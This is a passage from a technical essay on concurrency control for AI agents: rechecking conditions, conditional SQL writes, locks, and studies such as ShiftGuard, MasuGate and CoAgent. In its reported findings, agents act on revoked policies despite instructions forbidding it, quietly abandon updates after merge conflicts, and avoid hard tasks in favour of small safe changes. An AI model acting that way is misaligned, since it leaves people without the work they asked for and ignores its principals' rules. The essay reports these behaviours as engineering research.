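One accident can't show how often this happens, but the investigators saw similarities with the Clapham Junction collision of 1988. The immediate cause of that collision was a signaling technician's poor working practice. According to RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), 35 people died and 484 were injured. RAIB's three recommendations after Waterloo concerned the knowledge, attitudes and working habits of people who design, install and test signals. Stewart (2022), a letter from Britain's rail regulator in *RAIB Report*, lists all three as implemented.

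### Why railways can afford the hold

Railway engineers know their routes in advance, so they can work out every conflict among the junction's twelve routes before the first train runs. An agent that chooses its actions as it goes can't request all its locks at the start, and nobody has drawn up a table of which of those actions conflict.

The hold on 11-C lasts two to five minutes and doesn't include the decision, because the signaler decides before pressing the buttons. With snapshot S, the decision is made during the hold, and most of the forty minutes is spent waiting for a person to answer or for the agent to get to the task.

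One interlocking controls all the points and signals at the junction, so nobody can move points 5 through another system. Someone with access to the wiring can still defeat the interlocking, as happened at Waterloo, but few people have that access and they work under strict rules. The facts about S, however, are spread over several systems, and no single lock covers them all.

The route lock releases automatically, based on physical evidence, because a train can't leave a section while its wheels are still on that section's rails. When an agent's program stops responding, the lock service can usually release the lock only when the lease's timer runs out.

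An agent therefore usually lacks the known routes, the short holds and the single authority, and has only a weaker form of automatic release. The final step of deleting S is closer to the railway's situation. Once approval arrives, the deletion takes seconds and happens inside one storage system, which can block new restore jobs for that long with little inconvenience.

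## Rechecking at the moment of action

Many programs run their last recheck as a query and then send a separate request to delete S, which leaves a short gap between the two. If the gap lasts 200 milliseconds and invalidating changes occur at the rate assumed earlier, 0.1 an hour, the chance that a change falls in the gap is 0.1 × 0.2 / 3,600, or about 6 in a million. An organization whose agents made 10,000 such deletions a day would still make a wrong one about every 18 days.

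The figure holds only if changes happen at random times. Someone who wants the deletion to go wrong can wait for the check and make the change right after it. The same timing can happen by accident, for example if the agent and a set of nightly restore tests both start at midnight.

*Mind the Gap* tests three defenses for agents that leave a gap between checking a condition and acting on it. One rewrites the user's request so that the agent plans fewer check-then-act sequences, another stops the agent before a risky pair of calls, and the third merges the two calls into one tool. Together, they cut the share of runs with the vulnerability from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. The merged tool removes the model's processing time between calls, which shortened the gap by about 95%. Closing it completely requires the system that holds the data to do the check itself.

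### Optimistic concurrency control

In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) showed how a database can let tasks run without locks and check for conflicts only at the end. They called the method optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. If two tasks run at a time and each uses one of n records at random, they need a lock only about once every n tasks. With 1,000 records, a locking system makes every task take a lock, though only about one in 1,000 needs it.

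A task has up to three phases:

1. *Read.* The task reads what it needs and makes its changes in private copies. The database notes everything it read.
2. *Validation.* The database compares those notes with what other tasks have changed in the meantime.
3. *Write.* If nothing overlaps, the private copies replace the originals. Otherwise the task starts again.

For the comparison, the database numbers tasks as they finish writing. If the counter stands at 500 when the agent's task starts and at 503 when the agent is ready to delete S, the database checks what tasks 501, 502 and 503 changed. Validation fails if, for example, task 502 changed the list of restore jobs that the agent had read.

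In the simplest version, only one task at a time may validate and write. Otherwise, another task could change the list of jobs between the comparison and the deletion, which is the two-step mistake again. Optimistic control therefore still uses a lock, but only while a task validates and writes.

The database can store the changes of only a limited number of recent tasks. If a task has been reading for so long that the older entries are gone, validation fails even if nothing relevant has changed. Kung and Robinson assumed that such tasks would be very rare, but an agent waiting 40 minutes for a person to approve its action could easily be one.

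A task can also fail repeatedly, which they called starvation. Their remedy is to restart the task while keeping other tasks out of the validation step, which amounts to locking the whole database against writes until the task finishes. An agent shouldn't do this while it waits for a person, but it could take an ordinary lock on S for its third attempt.

### Conditional writes

In a conditional write, the agent sends the condition along with the change, so the database doesn't need to keep a record of everything the agent read. Several widely used systems support conditional writes.

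| Form | What the caller sends | When the write fails |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP If-Match | The ETag, a label the server gave to the version the caller read | The label has changed |
| Kubernetes resourceVersion | The version number of the object the caller read | The number has changed |
| DynamoDB condition expression | A test on the fields of the stored item, which can include a version number | The test is false |
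| SQL UPDATE with a WHERE clause | Any test that the database can evaluate | No row passes the test, so nothing changes |

Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, and HTTP, the protocol of the web, offer version checks. The other two can check either a version or a condition.

According to an HTTP specification edited by Fielding, such conditions on changes and deletions are meant to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. In *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, an individual's draft and not a standard, Jurkovikj (2026) proposes stricter rules for services that both people and agents change. A server would reject a change with status code 428 if it carries no condition and with 412 if its condition is out of date.

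The draft also has two requirements that are easier to overlook. Nothing else, including background jobs, data migrations and administrators' tools, may change the protected state between the comparison and the write. That state must include everything whose change could invalidate the action, including permissions.

After a 412, according to http.dev's *if match*, the client should fetch the current state, reapply its change and send it with the new label, because the old request would keep failing. This works for someone editing a document, but an agent's program that did it automatically would defeat the check. If a restore job had changed the record, the first request to delete S would fail, but the second would carry the new label and succeed. Before retrying, the program has to test the approved conditions against the new state and go back to the approver if any fail.

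### The statement that deletes S

If the storage system keeps its records in an SQL database, the recheck and the deletion can be a single statement:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots
SET deleted = TRUE
WHERE id = 'S'
  AND deleted = FALSE
  AND legal_hold = FALSE
  AND active_restores = 0;
```

The database returns the number of rows it changed. A count of one means every condition held and S is now marked as deleted. A count of zero means at least one condition failed or no snapshot S exists.

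The field `active_restores` is a counter that the scheduler has to maintain. In the same transaction in which it adds a restore job, it runs this:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots
SET active_restores = active_restores + 1
WHERE id = 'S' AND deleted = FALSE;
```

If this changes no row, the scheduler refuses the job. When both statements arrive at the same time, PostgreSQL lets one finish and then tests the other's conditions against the changed row. Either the job gets S and the deletion does nothing, or the deletion succeeds and the scheduler refuses the job. The counter also covers jobs created after the agent built its preview, which ordinary row locks miss.

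The statement only marks S, so another program has to free the disk space later. By then no job is reading from S, and none can start reading from it.

For a version check, `AND version = 41` would replace the last two conditions. The number has to come from the reading at 14:00. If the program looks up the version again at 14:40 and uses that, the check covers only the last few milliseconds and misses any changes made while the approver was deciding.

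### Version checks and condition checks in the same races

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShiftGuard, a test system that measures how many safe actions each kind of check blocks and how many unsafe ones it lets through. It covers sixteen operations that agents perform on company systems, such as restarting a job, deleting an unused file or granting a role.

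For each operation, the researchers paired changes that another program might make before the agent's write takes effect. In one example, an agent is about to promote a validated snapshot at version 17. An audit update raises the version to 18 but leaves the snapshot fit for promotion. A failed validation also raises it to 18 but makes promotion unsafe, so distinguishing the two cases requires checking the condition itself.

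The researchers ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database and had a second program make its change at the worst possible moment for each method, such as between the check and the write when these were separate steps. They ran 3,520 trials of each method: 1,600 with a change that made the action unsafe, 1,600 with a harmless change, and 320 with no change. A separate program judged the results from the database's log and final state.

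| Method | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write, no check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version check inside the write | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Condition check inside the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Row lock, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The separate check did no better than no check, because the other program always made its change after the check ran. The version check blocked the write after 80% of the harmless changes. It allowed the write after the other 20% because they only added a note to a different table, which didn't change the row's version. A stricter guard, which refused to write if anything in the database had changed, blocked the write after every harmless change and completed only 29.0% of the trials safely.

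The condition check's 74.4% is not necessarily a poor result, because in nearly half of the trials the action had become unsafe and blocking it was right. The judging program still counted about 700 of those trials as safe completions because it gave credit for a correct final state even if the other program had produced it.

The row lock scored highest because it made the other program wait until the agent had finished its check and write. The change that would have invalidated the action therefore came afterwards. This helps if the change can safely happen later, but if the change is a restore job that needs S, the delay doesn't help the colleague. Since the lock covered only the final check and the write, the whole transaction typically took about half a millisecond. The condition check took 0.19 milliseconds and the version check took 0.10.

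PostgreSQL can also look for such conflicts itself at its strictest setting, SERIALIZABLE. This setting matched the condition check's results, but the database made the agent retry in every trial where the other program had changed the row, and the typical time rose to 0.68 milliseconds.

### Forced races and random ones

In a second experiment, the changes came at random times. One, four or sixteen programs each made 20 changes a second to recently created records, while agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. Some changes were harmless, and the rest made the action unsafe.

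With sixteen programs, the longer pause and one harmless change in ten, 66.0% of the direct writes were unsafe. The separate check let through at most 0.2% in any configuration. It ran after the pause, on the same machine as the database, so the gap between the check and the write was a fraction of a millisecond and random changes almost never fell into it. A designer can expect similar results from accidental changes under heavy traffic, but the method offers no protection when something makes the change during that gap, and in the forced races it let through 45.5%. The version and condition checks let through no unsafe writes in either experiment.

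Random timing didn't stop the version check from blocking attempts needlessly. With sixteen programs and the longer pause, its needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. At 70%, the condition check safely completed 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the version check.

### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version check needs the version number that the agent saw, and a designer might let the language model include it in its request. ShiftGuard tested this with 3,456 proposals from three small open models, and the check let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases. When the program around the model instead recorded the number as it served the reading, the check let none through.

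The unsafe writes happened when a model miscopied the version number. If the model read version 17 but wrote 18, and another program's change then made the action unsafe and raised the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. Phi-4-mini, one of the three models, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and it accounted for practically all of the unsafe writes (4.9%). Larger models may copy more reliably, but the program already has the number, so there is no reason to depend on the model to copy it.

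The models' stated confidence could not replace a check either. The models rated about 87% of their proposals in the top tenth of the confidence scale, and these scores separated safe from unsafe actions little better than chance. They couldn't see the change, so they had no reason to doubt their proposals.

### Conditions missing from the check

The condition check's perfect score covers only the conditions that the researchers had written into it. They also tried five dangers that it didn't cover:

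- Somebody starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a role expires before the agent grants it.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot before the agent promotes an older one.
- Another program starts replacing a credential that the agent is about to replace.
- The computing quota runs out before the agent enlarges a job.

The condition check let all five changes through in every trial. The version check caught the three that also altered the record the agent was about to write. It missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which were recorded in other tables. A version check therefore gives some protection against conditions nobody thought of, and a designer who chooses the condition check gives up that protection in exchange for fewer needless blocks.

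A compromise is to list the harmless changes instead of the important facts. The storage system could keep a second version number for S that rises with every change except new tags and scan times. An expired approval recorded on S would then block the deletion even if nobody had written a condition about it. *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a companion to Jurkovikj's draft, proposes a similar label for web services, which stays the same as long as the server considers the meaning of the data unchanged. But the server applies one definition to everyone, so it can still block an action over a change the approver didn't care about.

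The researchers also deliberately broke the condition check. Without the permission condition, the check missed every change in permissions. It also missed them all when the condition read permissions from a copy that the system refreshed only occasionally. When the check tested a different record of the same kind, it let through 36.2% of the unsafe actions. Leaving out the data integrity condition did no harm, because another condition happened to catch the same cases.

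### Repairing a condition in another table

The obvious remedy for the file that somebody starts using is to add the missing condition to the statement: delete the file only if no row in the reference table points to it. This stopped the deletion when the reference was already there. When the two overlapped, it failed in all 100 trials:

1. Another program locks the file's row and adds a reference to the file, but hasn't finished its transaction.
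2. The agent's deletion starts and waits for the row.
3. The other program finishes, and the reference becomes visible to everyone.
4. The deletion continues, but it looks at the reference table as it stood in step 2, finds no reference and deletes the file.

The repair splits the deletion into two statements in one transaction. The first only locks the file's row, and the second tests the conditions and deletes. The second statement starts after the first has obtained the lock, so it reads the reference table afresh and finds the new row. With this change, none of the 100 overlapping trials deleted a file that was in use. The typical deletion time rose from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

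The condition that a newer backup of S exists has the same weakness, because the newer backup is in a different row. A clean-up script could delete it while the agent's statement is running. A lock on the record of the disk, here called D, solves this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM disks WHERE id = 'D' FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE snapshots AS s
SET deleted = TRUE
WHERE s.id = 'S'
  AND s.deleted = FALSE
  AND s.legal_hold = FALSE
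  AND s.active_restores = 0
  AND EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM snapshots AS n
    WHERE n.disk_id = s.disk_id
      AND n.created_at > s.created_at
      AND n.deleted = FALSE);
COMMIT;
```

Every program that deletes a backup of D has to lock the same record first. The agent takes the lock after the approval, so the lock lasts for milliseconds. The lock also stops the two agents in the deadlock example from deleting both copies of the data.

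### What the agent should learn from a refusal

An agent that gets an error often tries again. Zheng and colleagues tested models on cases where a change had made the action unsafe, so any retry was wrong, and varied the notice the models received about the refusal.

| Notice to the model | Cases in which it tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
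| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the current record and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition removed another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference. The models also differed widely. After the least informative notice, Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 96.5% of cases and Phi-4-mini in 21.8%.

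The SQL statement above reports only that it changed no rows, so the program should read the record again and tell the agent why the deletion failed, for example "S was not deleted because restore job 812 is reading from it". Without this explanation, the agent may look for another way to delete S or make retries that take time. The check is still needed to stop any retries that happen despite the notice.

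These results come from one local database, artificial traffic and small open models, and the researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes. The version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes, but that figure reflects the chosen mix and doesn't predict how often a company's own version checks would fail needlessly. The same team wrote the condition check and the program that judged it, so the two may miss the same errors. The causes of failure apply to other systems more readily than the percentages do, since a miscopied version number or a condition in another table would cause the same failure in any system built this way.

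### Permissions and other facts held elsewhere

If a separate service decides who may delete snapshots, the agent's program usually checks permission with it and then sends the write. ShiftGuard included this arrangement. The write still tested the other conditions, but not the permission, because the service had just confirmed it. When a revocation arrived between the two steps, the action went ahead anyway, which made 9.1% of all forced trials unsafe. Under random timing, the figure was at most 0.5%.

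To close the gap between the recheck and the action, the designer has to make the permission check part of the write. Every way of doing this needs support from the service that stores the permission.

The legal department's register can copy a hold to S by setting the `legal_hold` field. This is safe only if the register waits for the storage system to confirm the change before reporting the hold as in force. If the register reports the hold minutes before the field changes, the statement tests an old value in the meantime.

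The permission service can sign a short message that names the approver, the action and S, and the storage system can verify it during the write, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. But the signature stays valid after a revocation, so if the message expires after five seconds, a revoked approval can still be used for up to five seconds. To prevent this, the storage system needs the equivalent of a fencing token, a number that rises with each revocation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a related scheme that recalculates an agent's authority when the evidence for it changes and cancels stale authorizations.

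The permission service can hold the permission fixed until the deletion is done. A revocation made in the meantime waits a few milliseconds and takes effect afterward.

An approval can also go out of date while every fact about the resource stays the same, for example when the approver issues a different approval to replace it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, shows that a check on the resource alone still passes in this case. The target therefore has to verify that the approval is still in force and that it names the whole action. Checking each part of a justification separately isn't enough either, because an agent could combine the facts behind one approval with the permission from another. Each part would be genuine even though nobody had approved the combination.

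The recheck also has to query a system that reflects revocations. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five products that store facts for agents between tasks. None of them reliably withheld a fact after someone had marked it as revoked, and agents acted on revoked policies even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Querying the same store a second time gave no independent confirmation. The agent's memory may be good enough for planning the deletion, but the final recheck should query the register where the lawyers enter their holds.

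### Shared budgets and MasuGate

Some conditions fail because of other approved actions. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each transfer passes the check against the limit, both go through, and the team has spent 11. A database that checks only for two writes to the same record finds no conflict, because the transfers touch different accounts. They conflict because each changes the total that the other's permission depends on.

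Peng and Wu call this *stale authorization*, or *stale approval* when the outdated decision was a person's. Their standard for avoiding it, *policy-state serializability*, requires that the actions could have run one at a time in some order, with the same results as the actual run and with each action allowed by the rules as things stood immediately before it. An action that finished before another began must also come first in that order. Two transfers of 1 credit can't meet this standard, because whichever came second would have exceeded the budget.

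Their system, *MasuGate*, works like this:

1. The owner of the data declares which facts the rules may read and which facts each action changes, and gives related facts a shared name, such as "budget of the research team".
2. When an agent requests an action, MasuGate collects the names that the rules and the action involve and locks them.
3. It reads the current facts and applies the rules.
4. If they allow the action, it carries it out and records it in the same transaction, then releases the locks.

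In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that allowed 50. A version that checked first and wrote afterwards averaged 79.4 transfers, and one that used Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, in the same way averaged 80.8. MasuGate, a single lock around everything, and a hand-written database transaction each made exactly 50.

When each action took 10 milliseconds and the transfers were spread over sixteen budgets, the single lock was slower than MasuGate, completing 52.7 transfers a second against 86.4. With no such delay, the single lock was slightly faster. The hand-written transaction was about as fast as MasuGate, but it put the rules in the code that moves the money. Five changes to the rules meant changing 22 lines of that trusted code in the hand-written version. With MasuGate, the same changes took 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines in the separate rules.

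They then had one transfer wait a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget arrived:

| Method | Approved transfer | Unrelated transfers during the wait | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock on everything | Goes through | None finish | Waits |
| Recheck after the approval | Refused, because the budget is gone | All 16 finish | Goes through |
| Lock on that budget only | Goes through | All 16 finish | Waits, then refused |
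| Reservation | Goes through | All 16 finish | Refused at once |

The recheck prevented overspending, but the approval was wasted. In a larger version with up to 64 teams, rechecking lost every pending approval, while the budget locks and the reservations lost none. Each test included a competitor by design, so the results show what happens when someone else wants the same money, but not how often that happens.

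A simulated purchasing process tested a more realistic mix of rules, although scripts replaced the language models. Each purchase had to stay within a daily cost limit, a team budget and the item's stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let through 71.6 purchases on average, of which 59.0 were valid. It checks and charges the daily cost in one step, and that limit held in every run. It checked the team budget and stock in a separate step before the purchase, and one team and one item exceeded their limits in every run. MasuGate let through 70.6 purchases on average, all of them valid.

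As with the promise manager, these guarantees hold only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate. The data owner must also declare every action that affects the budget. The prototype kept its data in a single PostgreSQL database, and most outside services can't join the database's transactions. For those services, Peng and Wu suggest a reservation similar to try-confirm-cancel that keeps the money set aside while the outcome of a request is uncertain, but they haven't built or tested it.

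## What long-running agents do to the costs of each method

The row lock that did best in the ShiftGuard tests lasted about half a millisecond, because nothing slow happened while the program held it. A language-model agent does most of its slow work between reading the facts and acting on them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put a model's thinking time at seconds to minutes and the actions in between at milliseconds. If the agent holds a lock while it thinks, anyone else who needs the locked data has to wait. If it rechecks at the end instead, it may have to redo the thinking when the recheck fails.

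### How long agents work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure called the *50% time horizon* in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

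In January, METR (2026) counted only 31 of the set's 228 tasks as taking a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

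Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. The two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

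None of these figures measures the gap between reading a fact and acting on it. METR's horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent two, plus any time spent waiting for approval. If an agent read the facts about snapshot S at the start of such a task and deleted S at the end, the chance of an invalidating change would be about 18% at the rates assumed earlier, even if approval were instant. The easiest improvement is to read those facts again just before building the preview. Designers also need to measure the gap for their own agents, because no public benchmark reports it.

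The other parties changing the facts are increasingly agents too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's report, says that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

### Paying for the same work twice

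When a database transaction fails, the program runs the same code again in milliseconds. Escriva points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that an agent that retries must repeat the searching and reasoning it used to find out what to read, which takes minutes and uses more tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill for model use).

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what discarded agent work costs. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of tokens a day at list prices, and the Russian article reports 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. That comes to about $50 per agent hour, so throwing away two hours of work would cost about $100. The estimate is crude because the two figures may not describe the same researcher, and it leaves out the approver's time.

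Testing the conditions takes almost no time compared with the work an agent has to do after a recheck fails. Lyu and colleagues tested ATR, the Huawei prototype that links each pending action to its conditions, on a record of 4,093 things an agent had read. ATR found and tested the affected condition in 9.3 microseconds, and testing everything took about 2.6 milliseconds.

Optimistic concurrency control lets a task keep its changes in private copies until the final check. An agent repairing a live system can't do that, because it has to apply a change to find out whether it works. If its final check fails, its earlier changes are already in effect, and restarting the agent doesn't remove them.

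Private copies do work for files. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which agents scored 63.3% with separate copies of the code and 55.5% without them, while a single agent scored 57.2%. But the agents still have to combine their copies at the end. In one of the paper's examples, agent A writes a call to the function `f_A`, while agent B renames that function to `func_A` in another file. A line-by-line merge would find no conflict, but the program would be broken.

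### CoAgent's ten conflicts

Lyu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested CoAgent, which notifies agents when something they have read changes, against other methods on the same conflicts. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a test suite for repairing cloud services, which runs on a real Kubernetes cluster. For each task, they wrote a second one that would conflict with it if two agents worked at the same time. A trial counted as correct if it ended in a state that could have resulted from running one agent after the other. They ran each method ten times on each of the ten pairs, using DeepSeek's v4-flash, an inexpensive model.

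| Method | Speed, relative to one agent after the other | Tokens, relative to the same | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check at the end, restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Correct in about 5% fewer trials than one agent after the other |

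Locking was barely faster than running the agents one at a time. Agents read widely at the start and took a shared lock on everything they read, so two agents deadlocked when each tried to change something the other had read. The system then undid one agent's work and restarted it. Checking at the end was slower than running the agents one at a time, because most trials included a restart, and in the worst case it used 2.33 times as many tokens.

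These results are evidence against only particular versions of locking and rechecking. The locks covered everything an agent read and lasted until its task was over, whereas a lock on S that the agent takes after approval lasts milliseconds. The check at the end compared versions of everything the agent had read, and the only response to a failed check was a full restart. Nobody tested a condition check on a short list of facts. The researchers also chose pairs that were certain to conflict, so the speeds don't apply to agents that rarely touch the same things.

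### A canary built from the wrong image

In one of the ten conflicts, a faulty update has left a service called geo and two other services running the wrong *image*, the packaged copy of a program that the cluster starts. Agent A has to find every affected service and restore the right image. Agent B has to use whatever image geo is running to prepare a *canary release*, a second copy of geo that will later receive a small share of the traffic.

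Without coordination, the following happened:

1. A listed the services and found three with the wrong image.
2. B read geo's image, which was still the wrong one.
3. B created the canary from that image.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary had the bad image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary as a fourth faulty service. A saw the canary in its closing check but judged that it wasn't part of the incident. The canary wasn't running yet, so it triggered no alarm.

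The agents never changed the same object, so a version check on each object they wrote would have passed. This failure resembles the case of the two agents that each delete a backup because the other backup exists.

| Method | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Canary has the wrong image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
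| Check at the end, then restart | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

Under locking, B couldn't create the canary because A had locked the whole list of services for reading, and A couldn't repair geo because B had locked it for reading. After about 16 seconds, the system broke the deadlock by stopping B, which then had to wait for A and redo everything. With a check at the end, B threw away about 32 seconds of work. It had read the whole list of services at the start, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts, although only the one to geo affected the canary. B also couldn't tell from the failed check which part of its work to redo.

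With CoAgent, neither agent stopped. When A repaired geo, the system sent B a notice with the new image. B reread geo, decided that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected it with one command 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The canary's other settings didn't change.

### How the notices avoid going in circles

If every agent received a notice about every change, two agents could keep undoing each other's work. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. Both write 4. Each then gets a notice that the other number has changed and writes half of the new value, and this repeats without end.

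CoAgent therefore gives the agents a fixed order when they start, and notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent's reads don't show the second agent's changes, so it sets x to 4 and finishes. The second is notified that x is now 4, sets y to 2, and also finishes. The result is the same as if they had taken turns.

When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already changed, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's, and then reapplies the later agent's. This requires every tool to save what it needs to undo an action before taking it. It also requires every change to go through CoAgent, so a colleague who edits the cluster by hand triggers no notice.

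The guarantee covers the state after all the agents have finished. In the example, the canary had the wrong image for several seconds. This did no harm because the canary wasn't running, but if B's task had been to send traffic to it, users would have reached the faulty program before the correction.

### When the agent misjudges the change

CoAgent's guarantee requires the agent to judge correctly whether a notice is relevant. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance, and the trial ended in a wrong state. The researchers expect stronger models to do better but didn't test any.

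With 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and the uncertainty is probably greater because the trials repeat only ten situations. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each conflict, it would have a 64% chance of misjudging at least one over a long task with 20 conflicts.

METR's November update is a further reason for caution. METR's researchers had models design evaluations and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a new image affects a canary is a much narrower question, so these results don't predict the error rate, but they don't suggest that judgment improves as quickly as coding. Naming the failed condition in the notice may be an easier improvement, since models in the ShiftGuard experiment rarely repeated an unsafe action when the notice did this.

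### Locks in the hands of agents

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried both locks and version checks on much larger groups of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on one software project. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated by claiming tasks in a shared file, with a lock meant to keep two agents from claiming the same one.

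Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some asked for a lock they already had, and others edited the file without taking the lock. Even when locking worked as intended, twenty agents got as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

The program around the model can prevent most of these mistakes by taking and releasing the lock itself, and it should likewise supply the version number for a version check. A lease would also have freed the locks of crashed agents. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that managing locks demands far more of a model than using a system that enforces the rules without its help. Even with better code, agents would still have had to wait for each other as long as they held the lock while thinking.

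Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard problems. The version check may have contributed, because small changes are less likely to conflict, but Cursor didn't test the two explanations separately.

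Cursor responded by dividing the work differently. Planner agents create the tasks, workers each finish one without coordinating with the others, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. In a test project to build a web browser, hundreds of workers ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, with few conflicts. An agent added to resolve conflicts became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. This is a company's account of its own product, without controlled comparisons, but it suggests that dividing up the work can help more than a better lock or check. The approach works less well for approved actions on shared resources, because a planner can't keep a colleague's restore job away from S.

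### Short tasks, and updates that agents give up on

Rechecking adds far less overhead on shorter tasks. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) studied agents that act on a fact after someone has changed it, for example by booking a flight for June 14 after the traveler has moved the trip to June 21. Khan ran 900 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o under different protections and repeated them with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

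Locking removed the stale reads by silently dropping conflicting operations, so a designer who counted only errors would have seen a perfect result. For S, the colleague's 14:10 restore job would neither run nor wait, and nobody would tell the colleague. A test of any lock should therefore also count how many requests from people or agents never took effect.

In Khan's tests, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude. A check at the moment of writing added at most about 8%, compared with 83% in the CoAgent tests, probably because a failed check discarded less work. Each of Khan's operations consists of one read, one answer and one write, while CoAgent's agents had to restart a whole task. Khan chose his three tasks partly to produce conflicts. Stale reads occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on these tasks, and he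 doesn't present those rates as typical.

An agent that meets a conflict may also drop its work. Chroma, a database company, has agents that read a customer's data and write a shared wiki about it. In an early version, each agent edited its own copy, and the copies were merged with Git, a version control system for code. Escriva reports on eight cases in which an agent met a conflict. In three, the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in four it gave up because someone had changed the page since the agent last read it. One agent wrote, "I'll skip updating the root page to avoid further merge conflicts." Only in the eighth case was the update unnecessary.

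Some models in the ShiftGuard tests made the opposite mistake and repeated an action that had become unsafe. An agent can't be relied on to choose correctly between retrying and giving up, so the surrounding program should keep a refused action on a list until someone carries it out, replaces it or deliberately drops it.

### Chroma's locks without rollback

Chroma's agents take several minutes to process one batch of data. Escriva argues that with runs this long, a check at the end would keep failing. Ordinary locking leads to deadlocks, and breaking a deadlock normally throws away an agent's work.

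Chroma's method, called Fission, still uses locks. An agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when it first opens it, but not on pages that only appear in its search results. If two agents need the same page, the older batch takes precedence. Suppose batch 1 arrived at 10:00 and batch 2 at 10:01. If batch 2 needs a page that batch 1 has locked, it waits. If batch 1 needs a page that batch 2 has locked, batch 2 loses all its locks and has to start again. Only younger batches wait for older ones, so batches can't wait on each other in a circle. Batch 2 keeps its arrival time when it retries, so it eventually becomes the oldest and no other batch can take its locks.

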